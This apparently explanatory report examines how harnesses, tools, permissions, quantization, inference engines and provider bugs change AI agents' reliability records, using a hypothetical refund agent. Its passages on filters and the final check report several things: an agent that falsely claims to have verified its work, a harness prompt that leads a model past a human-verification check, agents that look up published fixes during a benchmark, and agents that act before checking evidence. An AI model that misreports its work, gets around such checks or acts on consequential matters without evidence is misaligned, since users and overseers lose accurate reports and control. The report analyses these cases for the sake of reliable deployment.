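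Automatic retries can let an agent finish a task when a tool fails briefly, but they are risky when the tool moves money. If a payment service issues a refund and the confirmation gets lost, a harness that repeats failed calls could refund the customer twice, even though the model called the tool only once.

Harnesses also differ in when they end a run. If a model's response is cut off at the maximum length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. In Li and colleagues' tests, openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. A third harness, OpenHands, ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept calling the editing tool without a required argument. In one of those 48 runs, Kimi had completed its design but had not yet written any code. The same design passed in PI and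 openJiuwen.

A final check before the agent stops may not help much. The openJiuwen harness prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. In 35 of 45 difficult tasks that Kimi failed with this harness, the agent still reported at the end that it had verified everything. The agent could not see the official tests, so it had to write its own, and passing those did not mean the work was correct.

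Sometimes the harness does so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grading also hid differences between models because it checked the format of the submission, not whether the records were true. When models had to do these steps themselves and were graded on the actual records, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models. A reliability record from the original setup would have mostly reflected the harness.

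### Large gaps and small ones

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between comparable leading models (*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 2026). Among the published results they collect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repair, but 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change of harness. They also tested three models in three harnesses of their own, running 100 tasks twice in each combination. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were 2.5 to 5 points apart.

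Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects. They ran seven models in three production harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model only one tool, a command line. Four of the models attempted about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, giving twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero.

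Liu and Han also reran each model with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning with the same harness. Swapping the model flipped 26%.

Some of the disagreement comes from mistaking chance for a harness effect. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant, so someone who had done only the second run would have reported an effect that may not exist. But chance can't explain a drop from 68% to 34%.

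A poor adapter, the code that hands benchmark tasks to a harness and collects its answers, can produce a gap that large. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, on the same model. The refund shop could similarly connect a new harness poorly to its order database and wrongly conclude that the harness is bad.

The harnesses in the two studies also differed in maturity. The simplest one Zhang, Xu and colleagues built had no retries, no output checks and no way to compress a long conversation. They allowed 50 steps per task, compared with 300 in Liu and Han's tests, which left less room to recover from an error. A simple harness can still perform well, since mini-SWE-agent can't compress conversations either and it kept up with the others. The choice of models also matters, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three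 with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, so the models were likely to differ less than the harnesses.

A shop that moves from one mature harness to another should therefore expect a small average change, while one that replaces a homemade harness could see a large one. But with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two mature harnesses on the large task set, probably because it does not prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. 34 of its runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits this explanation but is not statistically significant.

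The same harness did unusually well with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beating mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, in two runs each. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The shop can't treat a harness's result on one model or kind of task as evidence about another.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Upgrading a harness usually changes less than switching to a different one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the cumulative effect of upgrades by testing 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed open-weight model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task twice per release. The agent solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend over time.

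Token use, however, rose by roughly 70%, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The first message to the model had grown by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns per task. Each turn resends the whole conversation, so longer prompts and extra turns multiply each other's effect on token use.

Individual releases scored between 23% and 39%, but with only 50 tasks, some of that variation is chance. Two runs of the same release had different outcomes on 12.3% of tasks, close to the rerun figure that Liu and Han found. The average stayed steady, but the way the agent failed changed between releases. The share of tasks in which it produced some code ranged from 52% to 94%. A refund agent that started guessing on hard cases instead of giving up could keep the same success rate and still make many more wrong payments.

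Ben Sghaier and colleagues identify context management and the model interface (the code that formats requests to the model and reads its responses) as the riskiest parts to change, because changes there most often coincided with lower quality. But they count token use and tool calls, as well as tasks solved, as measures of quality. When they compared the code changes in each component with results across all releases, the only significant links were with token use or tool calls, not tasks solved. Releases that mostly added code to the model interface even used fewer tokens. The finding is therefore a better guide to where token use or tool calls may increase than to where an agent may start making mistakes.

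None of the reported regressions triggered the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs, not how well the agent works. A company that relies on a harness needs to stay on a fixed version and run its own test cases before each upgrade, because the developer's tests may not detect that the agent has got worse.

### Why the record belongs to the pair

A harness can help one model and hurt another. Li and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses on benchmarks that included 63 difficult command-line tasks. The table shows the share of these tasks that two of the models solved.

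| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

Claude did best in OpenHands and worst in PI, and GPT did the reverse. One reason may be that GPT set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, so it depended less on the harness to stop hung commands. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance, but Claude's 27-point gap is probably too large for that.

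The best harness also depended on the task. For four of the five models, it changed from one benchmark to another, while Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three. A developer's own harness was not always the best choice for its model. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on the third it scored 8 points lower there than in OpenHands. GPT never scored highest in Codex.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern on office and software work, with seven harnesses and ten models. No harness was best for every model. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, which suggests that a strong model can work around some of a harness's weaknesses. But those scores included partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, yet the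 share of tasks it completed in full still varied by 9 points between harnesses. The shop should look at full completion, because a refund doesn't help a customer if the agent approves it but never sends the money.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found the same effect on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, where switching between four harnesses changed one model's score by up to 0.267 out of 1.

The shop should also record how each run ended, because an agent can finish without succeeding. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether an agent stops normally with a checkable result and whether that result is right. Some of its 52,168 runs finished cleanly without solving the task, and others crashed after doing useful work. The harness that was best on one measure was not always best on the other. For a refund agent, a crash after payment may be worse than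 a crash before it, because nobody knows that the customer already has the money.

These results mean that a reliability record applies to a specific combination of model and harness. If the shop has tested its old model in a new harness and a new model in its old harness, it still does not know how the new model will perform in the new harness.

### Changes to tools

Removing a tool may do no harm if the model has another way to do the same job. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5's score on 45 tasks stayed within one task of its usual score. Removing tools can even help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. But if a shop removes the tool that shows its refund agent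 a customer's order history, the agent has no other way to check whether the customer has already had a refund.

Adding a tool changes the model's choices on every request, including requests that worked well without it. Adding a search assistant to an otherwise identical harness raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of two models. For the refund shop, a tool that issues store credit might be useful, but the agent could start offering credit to customers who are owed cash. The old record contains no evidence about that mistake because the agent couldn't have made it without the tool.

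Tool names matter because some models call particular tools whether or not the harness has them. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that the harness Goose does not have, and 68 of them were for "read" or "read_file". Goose is designed for models to read text files through its command line, and other models did so. In OpenCode, which has a "read" tool, Qwen made no calls to missing tools. These calls explain only part of Qwen's low score in Goose, since they occurred on 33 of the 261 tasks inspected. On some other tasks, Qwen identified what to do but never produced a plan it could carry out.

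When a shop renames its own tool, it usually sends the new name to the model with every request, but the old name may remain elsewhere, such as in the system prompt or in stored notes from earlier sessions. Searching all the text the harness sends for the old name is a quick way to find leftover references.

A tool's required arguments can matter as much as its name. Kimi repeatedly left out a required argument when it used OpenHands' editor, but avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

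The effect of a new tool description is harder to isolate, because developers often change several things at once. One Qwen Code release changed both how the harness formats tool definitions and the default sampling settings. The solve rate on 50 tasks rose from 27% to 34%, but nobody can tell which change was responsible, and with so few tasks the rise could be partly chance. If the shop rewrites a tool's description, it should release that edit by itself.

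A tool can also change while its name and description stay the same. In one Qwen Code release, developers rewrote the file-search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output. The agent still solved 26% of tasks, but it made 45% more tool calls and used 52% more tokens. A tool can also break because of the environment it runs in. OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time the agent uses them, so they fail on a computer without internet access. Liu and Han had to install the program in advance to test the harness fairly.

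For the refund agent, such changes could cost money. Suppose the order tool used to return the price of each item, and its supplier changes it to return the price including shipping. The model, prompt, harness and tool name stay the same, but the agent now refunds too much. The shop could catch this without running the agent by sending the tool a fixed set of old queries each day and comparing the answers with stored ones. This works only for tools that look things up, and the shop would need a test account to check a tool that moves money.

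### Permissions and safety

An agent's safety can change while its success rate stays the same. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents gather the necessary evidence before taking consequential actions. In its example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. The agent may refund the right charge for the right amount and still fail the test because it never checked that the charge was a duplicate.

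The model GLM-5.2 was run in two harnesses, ZCode and one built with the Inspect software, three times per case. On tasks that called for a single action, its success rates were similar, at 32.1% in ZCode and 31.3% in Inspect, but it failed in different ways. It acted too early in 66% of cases in ZCode, compared with 29% in Inspect. It took no action in 1% of cases in ZCode, compared with 37% in Inspect. A shop would much prefer the Inspect agent, which leaves some customers waiting, to the ZCode agent, which pays out before it has checked.

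Wider permissions can have a similar effect without any change in the model's decisions. Suppose the refund agent occasionally refunds a whole order when only one item was broken. If the order came to $320, the rule against refunds over $100 blocks the payment and a person corrects it. Then the shop raises the limit to $500. The model makes as many mistakes as before, but the $320 refund now goes through, and the shop loses $256 because the broken lamp was only $64. The old record of no payments above $100 isn't evidence that the agent handles larger refunds correctly, because the agent was never able to make one.

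New permissions can also change how an agent succeeds. Liu and Han gave agents internet access in early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix for the bug in 312 of 439 runs. Of those 312 runs, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the runs that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access, since a high score no longer showed that an agent could repair the bug itself. Someone who tested only Claude would have concluded that internet access made little difference.

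Removing access can also be unsafe. In a further experiment on 43 tasks, Lin and colleagues withheld one decisive record from three agents. The agents acted less often than before but still went ahead in about half of cases. If the shop removed its agent's access to customers' refund history for privacy reasons, some refunds that used to depend on that history might go through without it. After any permission change, the shop needs to test cases where the right decision is to stop.

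### Filters and approval steps

A reliability record collected with a filter or an approval step in place measures the agent and that control together. Suppose staff must approve every refund above $50. The agent decides 950 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the staff fix 20 of its 50 mistakes, so the recorded success rate is 97%. If the shop drops the approval step, the success rate falls to 95% and the number of mistakes rises from 30 to 50, even though the agent itself is no worse.

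The shop can predict this only if it logs what the agent proposed as well as what finally happened. The same applies to its rule against large payments. A record of zero payments above $100 could come from an agent that never tried to make one or from an agent that tried every day. If the log shows 12 blocked attempts in 1,000 cases, the shop should expect roughly 6 to 21 such payments per 1,000 without the rule. This is still an estimate, because a blocked agent receives the rejection and may behave differently afterward.

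A stricter filter can lower the success rate by blocking valid requests. If a new fraud filter blocks 2% of the 970 refunds that the agent used to handle correctly, or about 19, success falls from 97% to about 95%. The shop should count these cases separately from wrong decisions, because the remedy is to adjust the filter, not the model. It should also check what happens after a block. The model may be able to correct the call or pass the case to a person if the harness returns the reason for the rejection, but the customer may get no answer if the harness ends the run.

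A weaker control can raise an agent's score. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached a website's check that visitors are human. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of those harnesses ended the run there, and the agent scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, has a rule for unfinished work that automatically sent the model a general message to continue. The message overrode the model's decision to involve a person, and the model got past the check by itself and earned full marks. Many companies would prefer the two failed runs, in which the agent left the check to the user.

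Written warnings are a poor substitute for enforced rules. Lin and colleagues added a warning to the tasks with a missing record, saying that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe. It had no clear effect on how often any of the three agents acted. Showing the agent all the relevant tool responses together worked somewhat better: the Qwen agent acted in 13 of 43 cases, down from 23, though the reductions for the other two agents could have been chance. A rule in ordinary code that blocks any refund without a completed history check would not depend on how the model responds to a warning or to the way tool responses are presented.

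Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to Qwen Code's security components were consistently associated with neutral or better results. But they measured tasks solved and resources used, not harmful actions, so a change that removed a safeguard could have looked just as harmless. To test a guardrail change, the shop needs both valid refunds that should go through and invalid ones that the guardrail should stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask developers to publish each agent's permission rules, limits on side effects and human approval points alongside its score. A company deciding whether to remove one of those controls would find it at least as useful to know how often that control intervened.

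## Quantization, inference software and hardware

A hosting provider can move the refund agent's model to different chips, update the software that runs it, or store its weights at lower precision. None of these changes alters the shop's prompt, harness, tools or model name, but the agent sometimes works less well afterwards.

### Why identical weights give different outputs

Computers usually do a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

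Most such differences are too small to matter in a language model, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. That can change the rest of a long task, as happened in the pair of coding runs described earlier.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the changes in order come mainly from variation in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics chip (GPU), may split a long sum across several cores when the batch is small and keep it on one core when the batch is large. The refund agent's reply to a customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Engineers had often blamed parallel processing, because a GPU's many cores can finish their work in an unpredictable sequence,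 but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

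Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. On a shared server, one customer's request for identical answers can also slow down everyone else's requests. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that adding a single such request to a batch cut the server's output by 56%, and that operators mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

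Developers still adopted batch-invariant kernels quickly. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for running models. Its main rival, vLLM, also has one, and DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains its V4 model. Newer methods slow inference less. *CoRun* (2026), which controls the shape of each batch instead of replacing every kernel, raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant inference.

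In the versions that *Detent* (2026) tested, operators had to turn on the SGLang and vLLM modes themselves. Even then, the guarantee is incomplete. *Vosti* (2026) found numerical mismatches in both modes when it varied the batch size, how the server split a long prompt, and whether the server reused earlier computations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can also change a model's responses, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

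The refund agent's 97% came from a server whose load varied throughout the day, so it already includes the effects of that variation. A deterministic mode would make the agent repeatable but not more accurate, since it could make the same wrong refund every time.

### Inference engines

A company that runs an open-weight model itself must choose an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates tokens. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in five popular engines and compared the results with those from a reference engine, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, GPU and prompts the same, set the temperature to 0, and sent one request at a time so that the batch size could not vary.

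On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 math problems, the engines scored within half a point of each other for three of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best and worst engines were 10.2 points apart. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the gap was 16.6 points, from 78.5% in the reference engine to 61.9% in Ollama.

Hidden settings caused much of the score loss in these two cases. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing that token raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and DeepSeek's by 7.4. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already produced. Turning off the penalty raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points. A model solving a math problem often has to repeat the same numbers, and a refund agent has to repeat order numbers exactly. The shop should therefore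 check this setting before it switches engines.

Once the settings matched, smaller differences remained. Most of the engines save time by reusing computations for text they have already processed. Turning this feature off raised DeepSeek's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points in Ollama, or seven questions, and lowered it by 0.5 points in another engine, llama.cpp, or one question. Pape and colleagues found no numerical shortcut that consistently helped or hurt.

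The engines often disagreed on more answers than the difference in their scores suggests. Running the DeepSeek model, Ollama got about 219 fewer math problems right than the reference engine, but gave a different answer on more than 360. On some of these, both engines were wrong in different ways. Problems that only Ollama got right also offset some that only the reference engine got right. Changing the engine also shifted the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) by 8.9 points.

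These were single questions to small models, not agent tasks, and an agent can sometimes recover from a bad step. But the result is enough to reject the assumption that identical weights make a reliability record from one engine valid for another.

### How quantization works

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, at lower precision to save memory and money. Models usually come with 16-bit weights. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16.

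Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. A 4-bit version can represent sixteen evenly spaced values, 0.1 apart, so it rounds both 0.34 and 0.26 to 0.3. An 8-bit version can use steps of 0.00625, which keeps the rounded weights much closer to the originals. Suppose also that the refund agent approves or rejects a claim by adding two weights for each option and choosing the option with the larger sum.

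| Option | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (0.34 + 0.24) | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| Reject (0.26 + 0.28) | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.6 |

The 8-bit version still approves, but the 4-bit version rejects. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.05, so it could not have changed the decision if the two sums had been more than 0.2 apart. Real models add up far more numbers and use more sophisticated rounding, but close decisions are still the most at risk.

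### Agents at 8 bits and 4 bits

The best evidence on agents comes from Jang, Yang and colleagues' *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026). They used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They tested ten pairings of a model with retail or telecom tasks, and ran 456 conversations at each precision.

At 8 bits, no combination scored significantly worse than at 16 bits, and wrong tool calls in telecom did not increase. In retail, one Gemma model requested nonexistent records slightly more often, but the increase could be due to chance.

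At 4 bits, scores also showed no significant change in any combination. Gemma-4-31B's telecom score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were real tools that belonged to the customer, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone. The 16-bit model made the same mistake with the same tools 649 times, and the 4-bit model made it 1,646 times.

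The 4-bit agent scored nearly the same as the 16-bit agent because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, which usually gave the agent time to try something else. Jang and colleagues rescored the logs, counting a conversation as a success only if it had at most two failed calls, and the gap between the two agents grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. This is a projection, because they didn't rerun the agents under the stricter limit. Still, a refund agent that can't reverse a payment has less room for error than the benchmark allows.

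Results on individual tasks changed more than the overall score did. Of the 114 telecom tasks, the 4-bit Gemma model did worse than the 16-bit model on 33, better on 26 and the same on 55. Some of those differences would have appeared in a rerun at 16 bits, since each task's result was an average of only four attempts.

Jang and colleagues argue that quantization mostly amplifies mistakes a model already makes, because those mistakes occur on close decisions. Qwen-3.6-27B called missing tools in only 0.38% of cases at 16 bits, and the rate did not change significantly at 4 bits (0.47%). An existing weakness is a warning sign but doesn't reliably predict damage, since another Gemma model started with the same 19% error rate as the damaged one and showed no significant increase. Simply prompting the damaged model after each failed call, with a list of the available tools and a request to correct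 itself, cut its rate of calls to missing tools from 38.3% to 2.9% and raised its score to 71.3%.

Jang and colleagues found no sign that 4-bit agents get worse as a conversation grows. The 4-bit model made 1.3 to 2 times as many of these errors as the 16-bit one at every stage, and both made fewer in the quarter of cases with the longest context. However, a typical telecom conversation had only about 16 agent turns. The tests also kept the model's working memory of the conversation at 16 bits, so they provide no evidence about providers that compress it to fit very long inputs.

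Quantization can change how a coding agent works without clearly changing its score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with two common 4-bit methods on 115 programming problems, three times each. At 16 bits, the smallest Qwen model succeeded on 17 attempts without running its code and on another 10 after running it. With one of the 4-bit methods, it succeeded on none without running its code and on 25 after running it. The total fell only from 27 to 25, but a company that gave this agent no way to run code would have seen its performance collapse.

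The study found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the problems were so hard that it could easily have missed a real one. The largest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with the same 4-bit method. This drop of almost a quarter was just short of statistical significance.

The test closest to the refund agent is also the smallest. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested two small models on 20 order-management tasks in which a tool fails once and then works again. Neither precision was consistently better at recovering. On the tasks that both versions of a Qwen model could complete when the tool did not fail, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 50 points higher under one prompt and 35 points lower under another. Each comparison used only ten tasks, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

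Hu also found that a scoring rule could reverse the result. Under one prompt, the 8-bit Llama model often submitted a calculation such as "200.0 * 0.5" instead of the amount. The 8-bit model beat the 4-bit one by 28 points if the software accepted calculations, but lost by 15 if it required a plain number. The shop would have to test with its real payment tool to know which result applied.

There is less evidence on quantization below 4 bits, and the results look worse. In an exploratory part of Hu's study, a 3-bit Llama model recovered from none of 32 tool failures under one prompt, while the 4-bit version recovered from 38 of 44. Under another prompt, the 3-bit model recovered from 22 of 32.

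### Effects on safety behavior

Quantization can make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three small chat models. The 4-bit Llama model complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than its 16-bit version, but it also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 percentage points more often. The 4-bit Qwen3 model refused those harmless requests 8.6 points less often.

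*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in earlier work, in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Nobody can tell from the number of bits whether quantization will make a refund agent more suspicious or more gullible. The shop needs to test the agent with honest customers who have odd stories and dishonest customers who have plausible ones.

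### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

A provider can also make a model's output worse by mistake. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers for some users in August and early September 2025, although the weights had not changed. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to give users equivalent results on all three.

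On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers misrouted many more, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user could get bad answers for a whole conversation. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected.

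On August 25, Anthropic introduced a separate fault by misconfiguring some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

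The last fault, in how the TPUs selected the next token, dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, ran some steps at 32 bits. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. Anthropic added a workaround.

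On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse bug. The TPUs used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools turned on. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

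Anthropic rolled back the changes model by model between September 2 and 12, and finished correcting the routing on September 18. It also switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most likely tokens. The fix slightly changed which unlikely tokens the models could choose, so Anthropic noted that some customers might benefit from adjusting their sampling settings.

### Why the evaluations missed them

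Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand, and released changes to a small group of users first, but it concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovered from a single mistake, which hid the damage from the final score, much as the ten-error limit does on τ²-bench. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

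Such a fault may barely change an agent's score. Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes in 3% of cases on a normal server and 10% on a wrongly configured one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its success rate would fall from 97% to 96.9%. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it would still be 95.9%, and in a test of 1,000 cases a drop that small could easily be due to chance. A test run only on correctly configured servers would not have detected the fault.

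Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also checks new deployments for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. His criticism is fair, because comparing the approximate list of likely tokens with the exact one involves no statistical noise, although a bug that depended on batch size could have escaped that test too.

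On September 9, five weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed dates and affected models for two of the bugs. Before then, a customer whose three-month reliability record included August could not have known which days to question.

### Memory and processor limits

Many agents, such as coding agents, also install packages and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose operator sets how much memory and processing power it gets. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that changing only those limits changed Claude's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The company tested the same model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest gave each task its recommended resources and stopped it as soon as it exceeded them, while the loosest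 had no cap. Claude's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

The extra resources helped in different ways depending on how much the agent got. Up to about three times the recommended amount, they mainly prevented crashes from brief spikes in memory use. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have produced a wrong answer anyway.

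Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. The agent could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools. Under the strict limit, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch without these tools. A change in memory can therefore favor one model over another, even if both run in the same sandbox.

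The effect is smaller on less demanding work. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure this. It advises distrusting differences of less than 3 points between agents unless their resource settings match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

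Because the refund agent mostly sends short requests to other services, a smaller memory allowance would probably not affect it. The change might affect an agent that reconciles a year of refunds in a large spreadsheet.

### Which serving changes are safe

The evidence supports different levels of caution for different changes.

| Change | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 456 conversations per precision, in each of ten combinations | No significant harm found |
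| 16-bit to 4-bit weights | The same | Scores held, but wrong tool calls rose significantly in two combinations |
| 4-bit to 3-bit weights | 20 tasks, one model | Recovery from tool failures collapsed under one prompt |
| New inference engine | 1,319 math problems, five models | Within half a point for three models; gaps of 10 and 17 points for the others |
| Up to three times the recommended sandbox resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one Claude model | Fewer crashes, no significant change in success |
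| No cap on sandbox resources | The same | 6 points more success than under the strictest limit |

A finding of "no significant harm" doesn't rule out a real drop in score. In seven of the ten combinations that Jang and colleagues tested at 4 bits, they could rule out only changes of more than 7.5 points. A 7.5-point drop would more than triple the refund agent's mistakes. The shop can get a more precise answer by rerunning its own 1,000 cases. I would still treat a move to 8 bits as low risk, and a move to 4 bits as a change of model until the shop has compared the individual tool calls as well as the score.

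## Routing, fallbacks and hosting by several providers

Several models can answer under one product name. If some of the refund agent's cases go to a second model, its success rate is an average over both models, and that average can change even if neither model does. The formula is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where R is the overall success rate, sᵢ is the share of cases that go to model i, and rᵢ is that model's success rate on the cases it receives.

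Suppose the agent's usual model gets 97% of cases right, and its provider starts sending a random 10% of them to a cheaper model that gets 90% right. The overall rate falls to 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 90% = 96.3%. That is 37 mistakes in 1,000 cases instead of 30, a difference that chance often produces. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 10,000 cases from before it and as many from after. A log of which model handled each case would make detection much easier. If the cheaper model got 10 of its first 100 cases wrong, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a model with a 3% error rate makes at least 10 mistakes in only about 1 in 1,000 such samples.

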